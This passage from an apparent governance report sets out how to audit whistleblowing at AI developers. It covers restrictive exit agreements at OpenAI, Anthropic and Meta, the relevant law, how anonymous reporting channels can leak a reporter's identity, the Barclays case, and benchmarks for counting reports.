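Critics of management-system standards object that they reward paperwork, and a company could meet most of the table's criteria just by keeping good records. Some rating schemes already have this problem. For example, a company can meet the "strong speak-up culture" criterion in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by including clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to such a culture in its safety framework. In its July 2026 recommendations to Meta, the Future of Life Institute called the quality scores for Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought that Meta had undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise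 the company.

The objection holds for criteria that a document alone can meet, and the remedy is to add criteria on outcomes. ISO's definition of effectiveness allows this, because it covers achieving planned results as well as carrying out planned activities. Speeki's list of the indicators in clause 9.1.2 includes how many reports led to corrective action, whether reporters kept their jobs, and how much staff trust the system.

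For an AI developer, a board could add three outcome criteria:

- No model went on release while a concern about that release lacked a reasoned answer.
- Reporters who agree to speak to the auditor can explain why the company decided as it did, and recognise their own concern in the answer.
- Over two years, at least one concern led to a new test, a delay or a changed safeguard, or the company can show why none deserved to.

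Staff can game outcome measures too. A target for closing cases quickly encourages handlers to close them early, so under these criteria auditors credit answers rather than speed. A quota of upheld concerns would be worse, since managers could meet it by upholding trivial ones.

When the two kinds of criteria conflict, auditors should give more weight to the outcome. A company fails the audit if it launched a model while an engineer who raised a concern was still waiting for an answer, even if its triage notes are perfect. If it answered every concern before the launch but kept poor notes, it has met the more important criterion. It still needs better notes, because its success may depend on one conscientious officer who could leave.

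## Employment agreements that discourage reporting

A company can run a reporting channel that meets every recommendation in ISO 37002 while its contracts give staff reasons to stay silent. Contracts matter most when somebody leaves, because the company may then ask them to sign a new agreement. Suppose the engineer who found the mismatched checkpoint resigns after the launch with her doubts unresolved. Whether she talks to a regulator or a journalist will depend partly on what she signed, and even more on what she thinks it means.

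### Seven clauses

A court may refuse to enforce a contract that stops someone from reporting a crime or a danger, but few departing employees go to court. Suppose a departing engineer holds $2 million of vested equity (shares she has already earned) and thinks speaking up carries a 5% chance of losing it. Her expected loss is $100,000, plus legal fees. Seven clauses can deter her even if a judge would refuse to enforce them.

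- Confidentiality without an exception for reports to authorities. The law may let her tell a regulator, but the contract doesn't mention it, so she needs a lawyer to find out.
- Non-disparagement. The ban usually covers true statements, and nobody can say exactly where criticism begins, so a cautious person avoids milder remarks too.
- Secrecy about the agreement itself. She can't ask former colleagues how they read their contracts, and nobody can challenge a clause they have never heard of.
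- Forfeiture of equity. The company doesn't need to sue her. It can cancel her shares and leave her to sue for them.
- Notice to the employer before reporting. Complying costs nothing, but it gives her name to the people she is reporting.
- Waiver of awards. The SEC pays people whose information leads to a large penalty between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. An employee who thinks she has signed this away has less to set against a damaged career, and may never apply.
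- Compelled arbitration, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Even if she won, the next employee with the same clause might never hear about it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement banned former staff from ever criticising the company. She wrote that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it, and that anyone who declined to sign could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

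The exit letter from OpenAI (2024) gave departing employees with vested units, the company's form of equity, 60 days to sign a release or lose the units. The release, however, became void if they did not sign it within seven days. In return for signing, they received nothing beyond the units they had already earned. They had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone but their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and they were liable if any of these people disclosed them. If they broke these promises, OpenAI could take back the units and claim its legal costs.

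The ban on criticism was a little narrower than Vox's summary suggested. It covered disparaging statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", so a researcher could argue that she had published a warning to reduce a risk. She would have had to do so before an arbitrator, with the loser normally paying the winner's legal fees. However, one former employee who had signed wrote that fear of losing money had never affected any decision, and that confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power did more to keep researchers quiet.

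Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. TIME put the value of the equity he risked losing at about $2 million, which he thought was at least 85% of his family's net worth. By refusing, he remained free to criticise OpenAI, but he could not reveal its secrets because the confidentiality agreement from his first day still applied.

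In reply to the Vox report, Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he was embarrassed by the provision and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Days later, Gizmodo summarised a second Vox report, based on leaked documents, which said Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that used equity as leverage over former staff. Because a signature doesn't prove that he had read the provision, an auditor would look for emails in which lawyers explained it to him.

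OpenAI reversed its position on 23 May. According to CNBC, the company told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing clauses, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering most past employees.

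Outsiders couldn't tell who was in that majority. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), an online post, pointed out that few people had confirmed their release and that the secrecy clause made silence impossible to interpret. It asked former employees who were free to speak to say so publicly, which would make the others' silence more noticeable. One replied that the release email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the secrecy clause, so even thanking the company in public might have been a breach. This person asked HR for permission and got it.

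### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four signatories then working at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreement that bans criticism of the company over risk, and no retaliation for such criticism through vested pay or equity.
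2. A verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise risk-related concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. A culture in which staff may also raise these concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides whether the other processes have failed. In exchange, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first.

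A letter to the SEC's chair dated 1 July, on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, referred to a formal complaint they had already filed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reported that the whistleblowers urged the commissioners to investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements and review its efforts to fix them.

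The central dispute was whether staff needed permission to talk to regulators. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says the agreements appeared to require it, but OpenAI insisted it had never tried to stop staff from talking to them. The exit release partly supports OpenAI, since it let signers give information to any state or federal agency. But the complaint went beyond the release, and staff also sign agreements when they join.

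Senator Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI on 1 August for its revised templates and for the number of requests since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities. The second question would also be useful to an auditor, because every such request came from an employee who thought they had to ask permission.

### Anthropic's severance clauses

Neel Nanda, one of the letter's signatories, left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there. He later confirmed that he had signed a non-disparagement clause that he was not allowed to mention. He had no equity at risk and would have lost only the cash he received for signing if he had refused. Departing OpenAI employees had to sign to keep equity they already owned, which is a much stronger threat.

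Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in 2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and some contracts outside the US, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. The removals began after the reports about OpenAI, so the public criticism may have prompted them. In a follow-up, collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, he said that everyone was now free to disclose having signed, but that Anthropic would still honour mutual agreements. Nanda asked for a full release and got one. People who didn't ask may still be bound by the terms, even though they can disclose having signed them.

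Anthropic has since promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4) not to impose non-disparagement obligations on employees, candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer must leave them free to raise such concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. This meets most of the first Right to Warn principle, and under the policy, staff could report a contract that broke the promise.

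The promise doesn't explicitly include contractors. It also doesn't define a safety concern, so a departing employee who wants to criticise the speed of a launch has to guess whether that is a safety or a management issue. It doesn't cover confidentiality either, which would be the engineer's main problem because her evidence comes from an internal log.

### Meta and other developers

Meta provides the clearest recent case of a company enforcing such a clause. In 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a book criticising the company. Transformer reports that Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting it, and that the restriction was still in force late that year. The Future of Life Institute records a British MP's statement that she faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach, and Meta's reply that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.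 Her book was not mainly about AI safety, but her treatment could deter a Meta engineer from criticising a model launch. The Institute also notes that the US National Labor Relations Board found other Meta confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses unlawful.

Much less is public about what Google DeepMind, xAI or the Chinese developers ask departing employees to sign. Equity can discourage people from speaking out whatever their contract says, and the share lock-up at Anthropic may have this effect. A former OpenAI researcher who left to start a company told Fortune (2026) in July that his locked-up vested equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was stressed about what would happen to it. This is only indirect evidence, because he was talking about his finances and not about criticizing OpenAI.

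### What the law forbids

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to both private and listed companies. Three cases show how the SEC has interpreted the rule.

In 2015 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined KBR, an engineering contractor, $130,000. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The wording was enough for a fine, even though the SEC knew of nobody it had stopped from reporting.

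In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI's 2024 release also let signers talk to agencies but made them give up money. OpenAI could argue that its waiver covered only recovery from the company and so did not affect SEC awards, which come from a separate fund, but few departing employees with a seven-day deadline would have worked that out.

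D. E. Shaw, an investment firm, paid $10 million the same year. Its employment agreements had no exception for whistleblowers, and to collect deferred pay, departing employees had to state that they had filed no complaints. The firm kept using this release after telling staff in 2017 that they were free to contact regulators, so a policy that permits reporting does not guarantee that the contracts do.

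The rule helps the engineer only if her concern involves securities law, for instance if the company misled investors about its testing. California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects reports of any breach of law and forbids employers to adopt or enforce a policy that prevents these reports. If the employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report, the law presumes retaliation until the employer gives another reason.

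California also restricts gag clauses directly. Since 2022, a separation agreement may not stop a departing employee from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. The agreement must say so in words close to the statute's, and the employee must have at least five business days to consult a lawyer. The secrecy paragraph in OpenAI's release made an exception for sexual harassment and abuse but did not mention other unlawful conduct, so an auditor would have asked the company's lawyers whether the exception was enough to comply.

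All of these provisions apply only when someone suspects a breach of law. SB 53 goes further by barring contracts that stop some safety staff from reporting a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. When a danger breaks no law, what former employees may say often depends on how the company worded their agreements.

### Correcting a confidentiality clause

Employers have good reasons for confidentiality. Model weights and training methods are worth stealing, and details of how a model helped with a weapons task could themselves be dangerous. Colleagues may also argue less openly in a launch review if they expect to read their remarks in a newspaper. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from the broader category of confidential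 information, which also includes internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. The engineer needs to disclose two checkpoint identifiers and a launch date, which would not help a rival build anything.

OpenAI's 2024 release made the leaver promise to keep all its proprietary information secret unless the Chief Operating Officer agreed otherwise in writing. That information included policies, procedures, staffing and practices. The exception for agencies appeared seven paragraphs earlier and covered only state and federal ones, so it left out the EU's AI Office. It also applied to the release itself, while the confidentiality agreement from her first day stayed in force separately. A corrected clause could read:

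> Employee will keep OpenAI's proprietary information confidential. Neither this promise nor any earlier one prevents Employee from telling any of the following, in good faith, about a possible breach of law or a risk of serious harm: (a) a US, UK or EU authority responsible for the matter, (b) an OpenAI director or anyone OpenAI has named to receive concerns, or (c) Employee's own lawyer. Employee may give them the documents they need, does not have to tell OpenAI, and may keep any award. Employee may also describe the risk publicly, without revealing information that would help anyone copy or misuse a model.

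The exception lets staff give documents only to named authorities, so that nobody can use it to send training methods to a foreign intelligence service. It covers a broad range of subjects because the biologist who objects to a lawful launch needs it as much as the engineer does. US trade secrets law already protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, so the company gives up little by accepting most of the text. Managers would probably oppose the last sentence. Removing it would fall short of the Right to Warn principles but would not necessarily break any law.

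### Reviewing the contracts

The auditor starts by choosing a date early enough to include the oldest agreement that still restricts anyone. She then asks HR, the legal department, whoever administers equity, and the agencies that supply contractors for every template used since that date. Exit papers alone are not enough, because at OpenAI the ban on criticism was in the release but the threat to equity came from the unit grant agreements.

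Next she draws a sample of signed agreements, because negotiated versions may differ from the template. It should include those of everyone who left a safety team, plus a random selection from other leavers, current staff and contractors. If 5% of the remaining agreements contain an old clause, a random sample of 60 has only about a 5% chance of missing them all (0.95^60).

She then scores each clause. A clause passes if it places no limit on safety reports or states its own exception. It is unclear if the exception is incomplete or in another paragraph, and it fails if it restricts or penalises such reports with no exception that covers them. OpenAI's 2024 release would have scored badly:

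| Clause | What the release said | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Consent needed; separate exception for state and federal agencies | Unclear |
| Non-disparagement | No exception for safety concerns | Fail |
| Secrecy | Permanent, with no exception for safety concerns | Fail |
| Forfeiture | Sign or lose vested units; OpenAI may recover them after a breach | Fail |
| Notice | Leaver must tell HR of any legal order that requires her to speak | Unclear |
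| Awards | Leaver gives up money from agencies' claims on her behalf | Fail |
| Arbitration | Agency complaints exempt; other disputes private | Unclear |

Correcting a template does not release people who signed the old one, so the auditor needs a list of everyone under the old terms, with each person's release letter and proof that it arrived. The letter's wording also matters. Some former OpenAI staff received emails that released them, while others were told that the company "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker because the company could change its mind. The agreement also said that only a document signed by both parties could amend it, so an unsigned email from HR may not be enough. A proper letter is signed, names the clauses it releases, including the secrecy clause, and states what happens to mutual agreements.

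Finally, the auditor interviews former employees, including some who refused to sign an exit agreement. The company should first give each of them written permission to discuss the agreement with her, or those under the strictest terms will decline. She picks the names herself from payroll records. Before showing anyone the contract, she asks what they believe they may say, to whom, and what would happen if they said it. If a former employee whose clause was lifted two years ago still thinks they could lose their shares, the company needs to write to them again.

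## Whether anonymous reports stay anonymous

An employee who isn't sure what her contract lets her say can avoid the question by leaving her name off the report. A company that can't tell who she is can't dismiss her or cancel her shares. But the technical traces of sending the report (its metadata), the facts in it, or the way she writes can still reveal who she is. Companies' promises mostly cover metadata, but in a small research team the facts are more likely to identify her.

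### How an anonymous channel works

Most companies hire an outside provider to run the channel. The reporter submits her report and any files on the provider's web page and receives a case password. The company's case handlers read the report and reply through the same page, where she logs in with the password to answer them. They can exchange messages for months without her giving a name. If she loses the password, she has to start again, since nobody knows where to send a new one.

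An Anthropic employee has publicly described finding the company's reporting policy through an internal short link and following it to an outside platform. Staff can also open the platform from a personal device or after they have left the company. AIWI identifies the provider as NAVEX. OpenAI's Integrity Line uses a web address that belongs to EQS, another compliance software company, and accepts both spoken and written reports.

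OpenAI (2026) says of anonymous reporters, "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". Anthropic likewise says it cannot identify them. EQS claims that its platform keeps only the report, without the sender's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) or any other data that could be traced to the sender. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its policy didn't provide for anonymous reporting. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to provide for it, so an auditor at xAI should ask whether the policy has changed.

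### Checking the claims

OpenAI's promise of anonymity covers only the information it can get from the Integrity Line, not what the line's provider keeps or what OpenAI's own network records about the laptop the reporter used.

The auditor can start with the provider's contract. It should list what the provider records about each visitor, how long it keeps those records, and which other companies handle the data. It should also bar the customer from asking for the records, even during a leak investigation. EQS uses AI to translate reports, rate their severity and route them, so the text may pass through a language model, and an AI developer should make sure that model isn't its own.

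Someone with technical knowledge should review the log settings. According to its *Security* page, EthicsPortal, a small provider, doesn't store IP addresses but keeps a one-way hash of each (a code calculated from the address) to limit how many requests one visitor can send. The page describes the hash as impossible to reverse. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, but many connections still use an older format with only about 4.3 billion addresses, and a good graphics card can hash them all in seconds and look for a match. Mixing a secret value into the calculation prevents this, as long as nobody who has the hashes also has the secret, so the auditor should ask whether there is a secret value and who holds it.

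EthicsPortal also strips uploaded files of hidden data such as the author's name or the camera's location. That doesn't help if the engineer uploads a screenshot with her username in the corner. For a phone line, the auditor should find out whether handlers receive a recording or only a transcript, because colleagues might recognise the voice.

Administrator rights depend on how the customer sets up the system. According to EQS's *Security* page, case handlers see only the countries and categories they are responsible for, and a company can require two people for critical functions. The auditor needs an export of the live settings that lists every account able to open a safety report. If the head of evaluations is on that list, he can read an engineer's concern about her team's test.

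Report handlers can sensibly use single sign-on, one company login for many services. Using it for reporters would be a serious flaw, because the company's login server would record who opened the form and when. An internal short link poses a similar but smaller risk, because the server behind it may record who clicked it. OpenAI's policy document contains such a link alongside the public address.

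Work devices are the hardest part to check. AI developers have good reason to monitor staff laptops, since someone might steal a valuable model. If the monitoring software records that a laptop opened the reporting site at 9:14 p.m., and the case system shows that a report arrived at 9:31, anyone who can see both records can identify the reporter. No reporting-service provider can prevent this, so the company has to exclude the reporting site from its logs or tell staff plainly to use their own phones.

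The auditor can also test anonymity directly by sending a made-up report from an ordinary work laptop. She tells the security team which day she sent it and asks them to use every tool they have to identify the laptop. If they succeed, the company should stop promising anonymity until it has fixed the leak. If they fail, the report may still be traceable with tools they didn't think to use.

### Forty people, then three

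Suppose 40 people can see the results of a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. Twelve of them attended the meeting about it, and three objected aloud. Someone then files an anonymous report: "The team ignored objections to the biology result at Thursday's meeting."

A report's anonymity set is the people who could have written it, given what the reader knows. If a report mentions only a result that 40 people knew about, a manager who picks one of them at random has a one in 40 chance of naming the writer. If the report also mentions a meeting, and that narrows the set to 12, his chance rises to one in 12. If he then correctly assumes that one of the three people who objected wrote it, his chance rises to one in three.

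If three people raise a concern in a meeting and an anonymous report about it follows, their manager may assume that one of them wrote it. If he guesses at random, he will be wrong two times in three, and a colleague who reported nothing will take the blame. He may not bother to guess, because he can leave all three off the next project. The report may also have come from someone who stayed silent in the meeting.

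A general promise of anonymity is most reliable when many people could have written the report. At a company with 5,000 staff, almost anyone could have reported a false expense claim, but perhaps six people could have reported a flaw in one evaluation. The second report is easier to trace even though the provider's software is equally secure for both. Restricting access to information for security further reduces the number of people who could have written a report. Anthropic's promise to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees helps, because any of them could have raised a concern about a redacted passage.

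The Anthropic employee who described the reporting platform acknowledged that sometimes only one person could have written a report. In those cases, he saw little the company could do beyond its commitment not to retaliate, and he invited suggestions. Policies would serve staff better if they included this limitation too.

Messages between the handler and the reporter can further narrow the set of people who might have written the report. If a handler asks the engineer which log shows the problem, her answer may narrow the set to the few people who ever open that log. Using the same password for two reports also narrows it by linking them. If 12 people could have written the first report and 15 the second, perhaps only two could have written both.

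For each closed case, an auditor can list the facts in the report and use access lists and calendars to count how many people knew all of them. This count is the size of the report's anonymity set. Because counting these people also narrows down who wrote the report, someone outside the company should do it and give the company only the number. The company could then set a threshold, say ten people, below which handlers must warn the reporter before asking for more details.

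### Writing style

Software can also identify authors from habits such as word choice and punctuation. In *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (2012), Narayanan and colleagues compared anonymous blog posts with writing by 100,000 people. Their program's first guess was right about 20% of the time. When it was allowed to decline to answer, more than 80% of its guesses were right, but it identified only about half as many authors.

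Language models can combine writing style with facts to identify anonymous writers. In late 2025, Anthropic published interviews with scientists after removing identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary models with web search to link six of 24 of these interviews to specific scientific publications. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen and colleagues, 2026) matched pseudonymous online profiles. Its best method found 68% of the true matches when set so that nine in ten of its guesses were right, while older methods found almost none.

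Neither of these studies tested short reports inside a company, so their error rates don't carry over directly. A hotline report may run to only 100 words, which gives software little writing style to analyze. But the company has few candidate authors to compare and years of messages from each.

Even a weak clue can point strongly to a report's author when few people could have written it. Suppose the wording of a report is five times as likely to come from its true author as from any one of her colleagues. If 40 people, including her, were otherwise equally likely to have written it, the clue raises the probability that she did from 2.5% to 11% (5 in 44). If there were only three, it raises the probability from 33% to 71% (5 in 7).

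An engineer who wants to report a safety concern anonymously could ask a language model to rewrite her report. This would hide her writing style, but the facts in the report could still identify her. She shouldn't use her employer's model on a work account, because the company might then have her first draft on file.

### The Barclays letters

The best-documented attempt to identify an anonymous author took place at Barclays, the British bank, and relied on a postage stamp. In June 2016 a board member received a letter signed "John Q. Public". The author, who claimed to be a shareholder, objected to the hiring of a senior executive and to how the chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with personal issues about that man at a previous employer. Three days later the bank's New York office received a second letter with similar concerns, from people who described themselves as employees. *NYDFS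 fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* (Hamblin, 2019) reports that they signed it "Concerned FIGers", a reference to the bank's Financial Institutions Group. The signature therefore narrowed the set of people who could have written the letter.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two British regulators that investigated, gives the dates in its *Final Notice* (2018). Staley believed that the letters were false, malicious and probably written by outsiders. On 28 June he asked the bank's security department to find the author of the first one. The next day senior colleagues, including the heads of compliance and legal, advised him against it, and he stopped. On 8 July compliance told him that the allegations appeared unsubstantiated and that it would not try to identify the author in this case. Staley took this to mean that the letter no longer counted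 as whistleblowing. On 11 July he told the security department that he had clearance.

A Barclays employee in the United States then used the envelope to try to trace the letter. By 27 July his contacts had given him the date, time, place and cost of the postage purchase. Hamblin, drawing on the New York regulator's findings, reports that a postal inspector provided this help after the bank said the letter was a threat and involved possible crime. The security department next asked for video of the purchase but couldn't get any, and on 3 August it told Staley that it had failed. Although the author had sent a paper letter by post under a false name, video of the purchase could have shown who they were.

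The regulators described Staley's state of mind differently. The British notice treats the July call as a misunderstanding that he should have cleared up. In the New York account, the head of whistleblowing told him that the narrow exceptions to confidentiality did not apply, and he resumed the search three days later. Nobody wrote the advice down, and Compliance recorded the call as an update to Staley with no follow-up issues.

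The two British regulators fined Staley a combined £642,430. According to the Bank of England, they found that he had failed to act with due care but did not find that he lacked integrity. The BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach* adds that Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000 and that New York fined the bank. Staley kept his job, and his fines and lost bonus came to about a quarter of his pay for the year before the breach.

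Barclays already had a rule against identifying anonymous whistleblowers, with one exception for reports that the whistleblowing team had found both false and malicious. Staley, the chief executive, reached that conclusion himself within days, while he was a subject of the complaint. Barclays had also exempted its most senior managers and directors from its annual whistleblowing training, according to Hamblin. An auditor who finds a similar exception at an AI developer should check who decides when it applies, and whether the security team knows that the chief executive can't make that decision.

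### Remedies and their costs

Five remedies deal with different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it hides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An outside intermediary restates the concern | Writing style and details that point to the author | Fees, and a risk that the warning loses force |
| Delayed or batched delivery | When the author wrote the report | Days lost before a launch |
| Escrow until a second person reports the same matter | That one person spoke up alone | Single witnesses go unheard |
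| Cryptographic proof of employment | The author's name, while confirming that she works there | New software, and every employee has to enrol |
| Written ban on trying to identify reporters | Nothing | Little, but the company has to detect breaches |

An intermediary could be a law firm or an independent ombudsman who hears the full story, decides with the reporter which details are safe to pass on, and relays the investigators' questions. For a safety concern, the intermediary has to understand model evaluations and be allowed to see restricted material, and few people meet both requirements. The reporter's confidentiality agreement also has to let her talk to the intermediary. Restating a concern can also soften it, as happened before the Challenger launch, so the reporter should approve the wording before the intermediary sends it.

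Batching hides a report only if there are others in the batch. If a developer gets 12 safety reports a year at random times and delivers them weekly, a given report has about a one in five chance of sharing its week with another (1 − (51/52)^11). A report that is alone in its batch arrives later but is no better hidden. A random delay of a few hours would at least separate the report from the laptop's log entry, and is short enough for the engineer to accept six days before a launch.

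Escrow holds a report, unread, until somebody else reports the same matter. Callisto, a US non-profit, uses it for reports of sexual assault, because survivors may be willing to come forward if they know that the same person attacked someone else. Escrow suits patterns that many people see, such as managers pressing testers to change their results. But if 12 people notice a problem and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, at least one report comes in 72% of the time and at least two only 34% of the time. Escrow would therefore hold back more than half of the cases that would otherwise be reported. The engineer found her mismatch by luck, so her report might never be read. An escrow for safety concerns needs a release date, and she should be able to set it to the day before the launch.

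Cryptographers have worked on ways to prove group membership anonymously since at least 2001, when Rivest, Shamir and Tauman described ring signatures in *How to Leak a Secret*. Each member of a group has a secret key and can use it to sign a message so that anyone can verify that somebody in the group signed it, but not who. At Barclays, Staley thought the first letter fell outside the whistleblowing policy because its author claimed to be a shareholder. If the author was an employee, an anonymous proof of employment would have removed that argument.

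Wechta, Kutyłowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Anonymous Inbox*, propose a full system built around the EU Directive. It separates enrolment from reporting, gives each entitled person a pseudonym, and divides control among several organisations. It also keeps logs that an auditor can check for missed deadlines. The design allows "controlled identity disclosure", which means that somebody can reveal a reporter's identity under set conditions, and anyone considering such a system should find out who. Cryptography also doesn't hide identifying details in what a report says, and proving that the reporter belongs to a group gives little protection if the group has only three people.

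A written ban on identifying anonymous reporters is the easiest remedy, and OpenAI's has become weaker. Its October 2024 policy (OpenAI, 2024) prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The January 2026 version doesn't contain that sentence. It says that OpenAI will respect a request for anonymity, and an appendix for EU staff bars the company from disclosing information that could reveal a reporter. Neither provision plainly forbids a manager from trying to identify a reporter. OpenAI may have kept the ban in an internal policy, or thought it unnecessary once it had no access to metadata, but something other than metadata would give away the person who wrote the biology report.

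A ban on identifying anonymous reporters should also cover accidental identification. OpenAI lists mishandling restricted data as misconduct. If an engineer attaches a restricted log to her report, the security team could open a leak investigation and identify her without meaning to.

The Barclays case shows how to check whether a company is keeping to a ban on trying to identify anonymous whistleblowers. By the time of its New York settlement, the bank had already introduced procedures to keep complaints away from the people they were about, but it still had to write a plan to improve compliance and oversight (Orrick, 2018). The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Written Notice* (2018) also required it to report how many times it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower in each year from 2018 to 2020, along with the steps it took and the records. A senior manager had to certify that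 the report was complete.

An auditor can ask an AI developer how many times it has tried to identify anonymous reporters. If the answer is zero, she should check for attempts herself in the security team's job tickets, the searches run on staff activity logs in the days after each report, and the company's requests to the reporting line's provider.

### Detail and anonymity

OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague, which is fair. But the details that expose an author are often different from the ones an investigator needs. The engineer could write any of these:

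- "I'm worried about how we test models." Anyone could have written this, and there is nothing to check.
- "The scores for Monday's launch may come from an earlier checkpoint. Compare the identifier in the test log with the one in the release plan." Everyone with access to both documents could have written it, and an investigator can check it in an afternoon.
- "While looking into storage costs on Tuesday, I opened the test log and saw the wrong identifier." Only she could have written this, and it is no easier to check than the version above.

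The company can help protect reporters' anonymity by using the reporting form to ask what it should check and where, and to advise reporters to leave out how they found the problem. Handlers can also request the logs for the last three launches instead of one, to make it harder for the evaluation team to tell which launch prompted the request. That takes more work, and the team may still guess.

Anonymous reporting can't hide the reporter's identity when the evidence is something only she experienced. If a manager told her in a one-to-one meeting to drop the matter, she can't report it without identifying herself to him. A handler should tell her so before she sends anything more. She may do better with a confidential report to someone outside her manager's control, since the company can more easily protect her from a bad review if it knows who she is.

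## Case records on report volumes, substantiation and retaliation

Every report an employee submits, named or anonymous, should leave a file with the date sent, a category, the people who handled it and the outcome. At a retailer that gets thousands of complaints about managers and missing stock, a compliance team can usefully summarize a year of files in a page of figures for the board. An AI developer may get one or two reports a year about the safety of its models, so an auditor will learn more by reading them than by counting them.

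### The measures and their benchmarks

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) is based on 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees received in 2025. NAVEX sells hotlines and case-management software, and the sample consists of its customers. NAVEX's press release (2026) calls the data "gold standard", which an auditor should read as advertising.

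| Measure | Formula | NAVEX figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | Reports from all channels ÷ employees × 100 | 1.65 |
| Substantiation rate | Allegations found wholly or partly correct ÷ allegations found either correct or incorrect | 44% |
| Anonymous share | Reports without a name ÷ all reports | 55% |
| Days to closure | Calendar days from receipt to closing; take the median | 28 |
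| Share reaching the board | Reports that the board's papers describe ÷ reports received | No benchmark |
| Retaliation claims made | People who allege retaliation ÷ people known to have reported | 1.2% of all reports |
| Retaliation claims upheld | Claims upheld ÷ claims decided | 16% |

The retaliation figures are shares of all the reports in the sample. The others are NAVEX's medians across organisations. The choice matters because dividing all 2.37 million reports by all 77 million employees gives 3.1 reports per 100 employees, nearly twice the median.

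The substantiation formula leaves out cases that investigators close for lack of information. Suppose a company gets 20 allegations, finds six correct and six incorrect, and cannot resolve the other eight. Its substantiation rate is 50%, although it confirmed only 30% of the allegations. This probably affects anonymous reports most, because in the median organisation only 31% of anonymous reporters ever log back in, so most of the handlers' questions go unread.

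A closed case may also still be undecided. Depending on the category, companies in the NAVEX sample closed between 15% and 25% of cases within a day of receiving them, and NAVEX warns that many of these are still under investigation in another department. The 28-day median closure time is too long for an engineer whose company will launch in six days, and only 11% of organisations had a median under ten days. The median gap between an incident and its report was eight days, so a typical reporter in her position would file after the launch.

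NAVEX has no figure for the share of reports that reach the board, so an auditor has to calculate it from board papers. At Anthropic, the share should be 100% for possible breaches of its safety framework, because the company promises its board quarterly updates on all of them. At other companies, directors may learn only how many reports came in. The Australian companies regulator, ASIC (2025), surveyed 134 companies and found that 92% told senior management or a governance committee how many reports they had received, but only 43% included how long the cases had taken.

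ASIC's survey also corrects a bias in the NAVEX data. NAVEX leaves out every organisation with fewer than ten reports in the year, so it would omit a developer with 600 staff and nine reports, a rate of 1.5 per 100, as well as any company whose channel nobody uses. ASIC included such companies and found a median of 0.22 reports per 100 employees, with no reports at 30 of the 134 companies. ASIC's figures and NAVEX's are not directly comparable, because the definitions differ and ASIC did not verify the companies' answers. But the gap is large enough to affect how an auditor judges a developer, since a rate of 0.3 per 100 employees would be near the bottom of NAVEX's sample and above the median in ASIC's.

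### Why more reports can be good news

The number of reports a company logs depends on how many problems staff notice, what share of those problems they report, and what share of the reports are logged. If staff at one company notice 200 problems and report 5% of them, and staff at another notice 60 and report half, the first company logs 10 reports and the second logs 30, assuming both log every report. The second company logs more reports even though it has fewer problems. Its managers also know about more of them.

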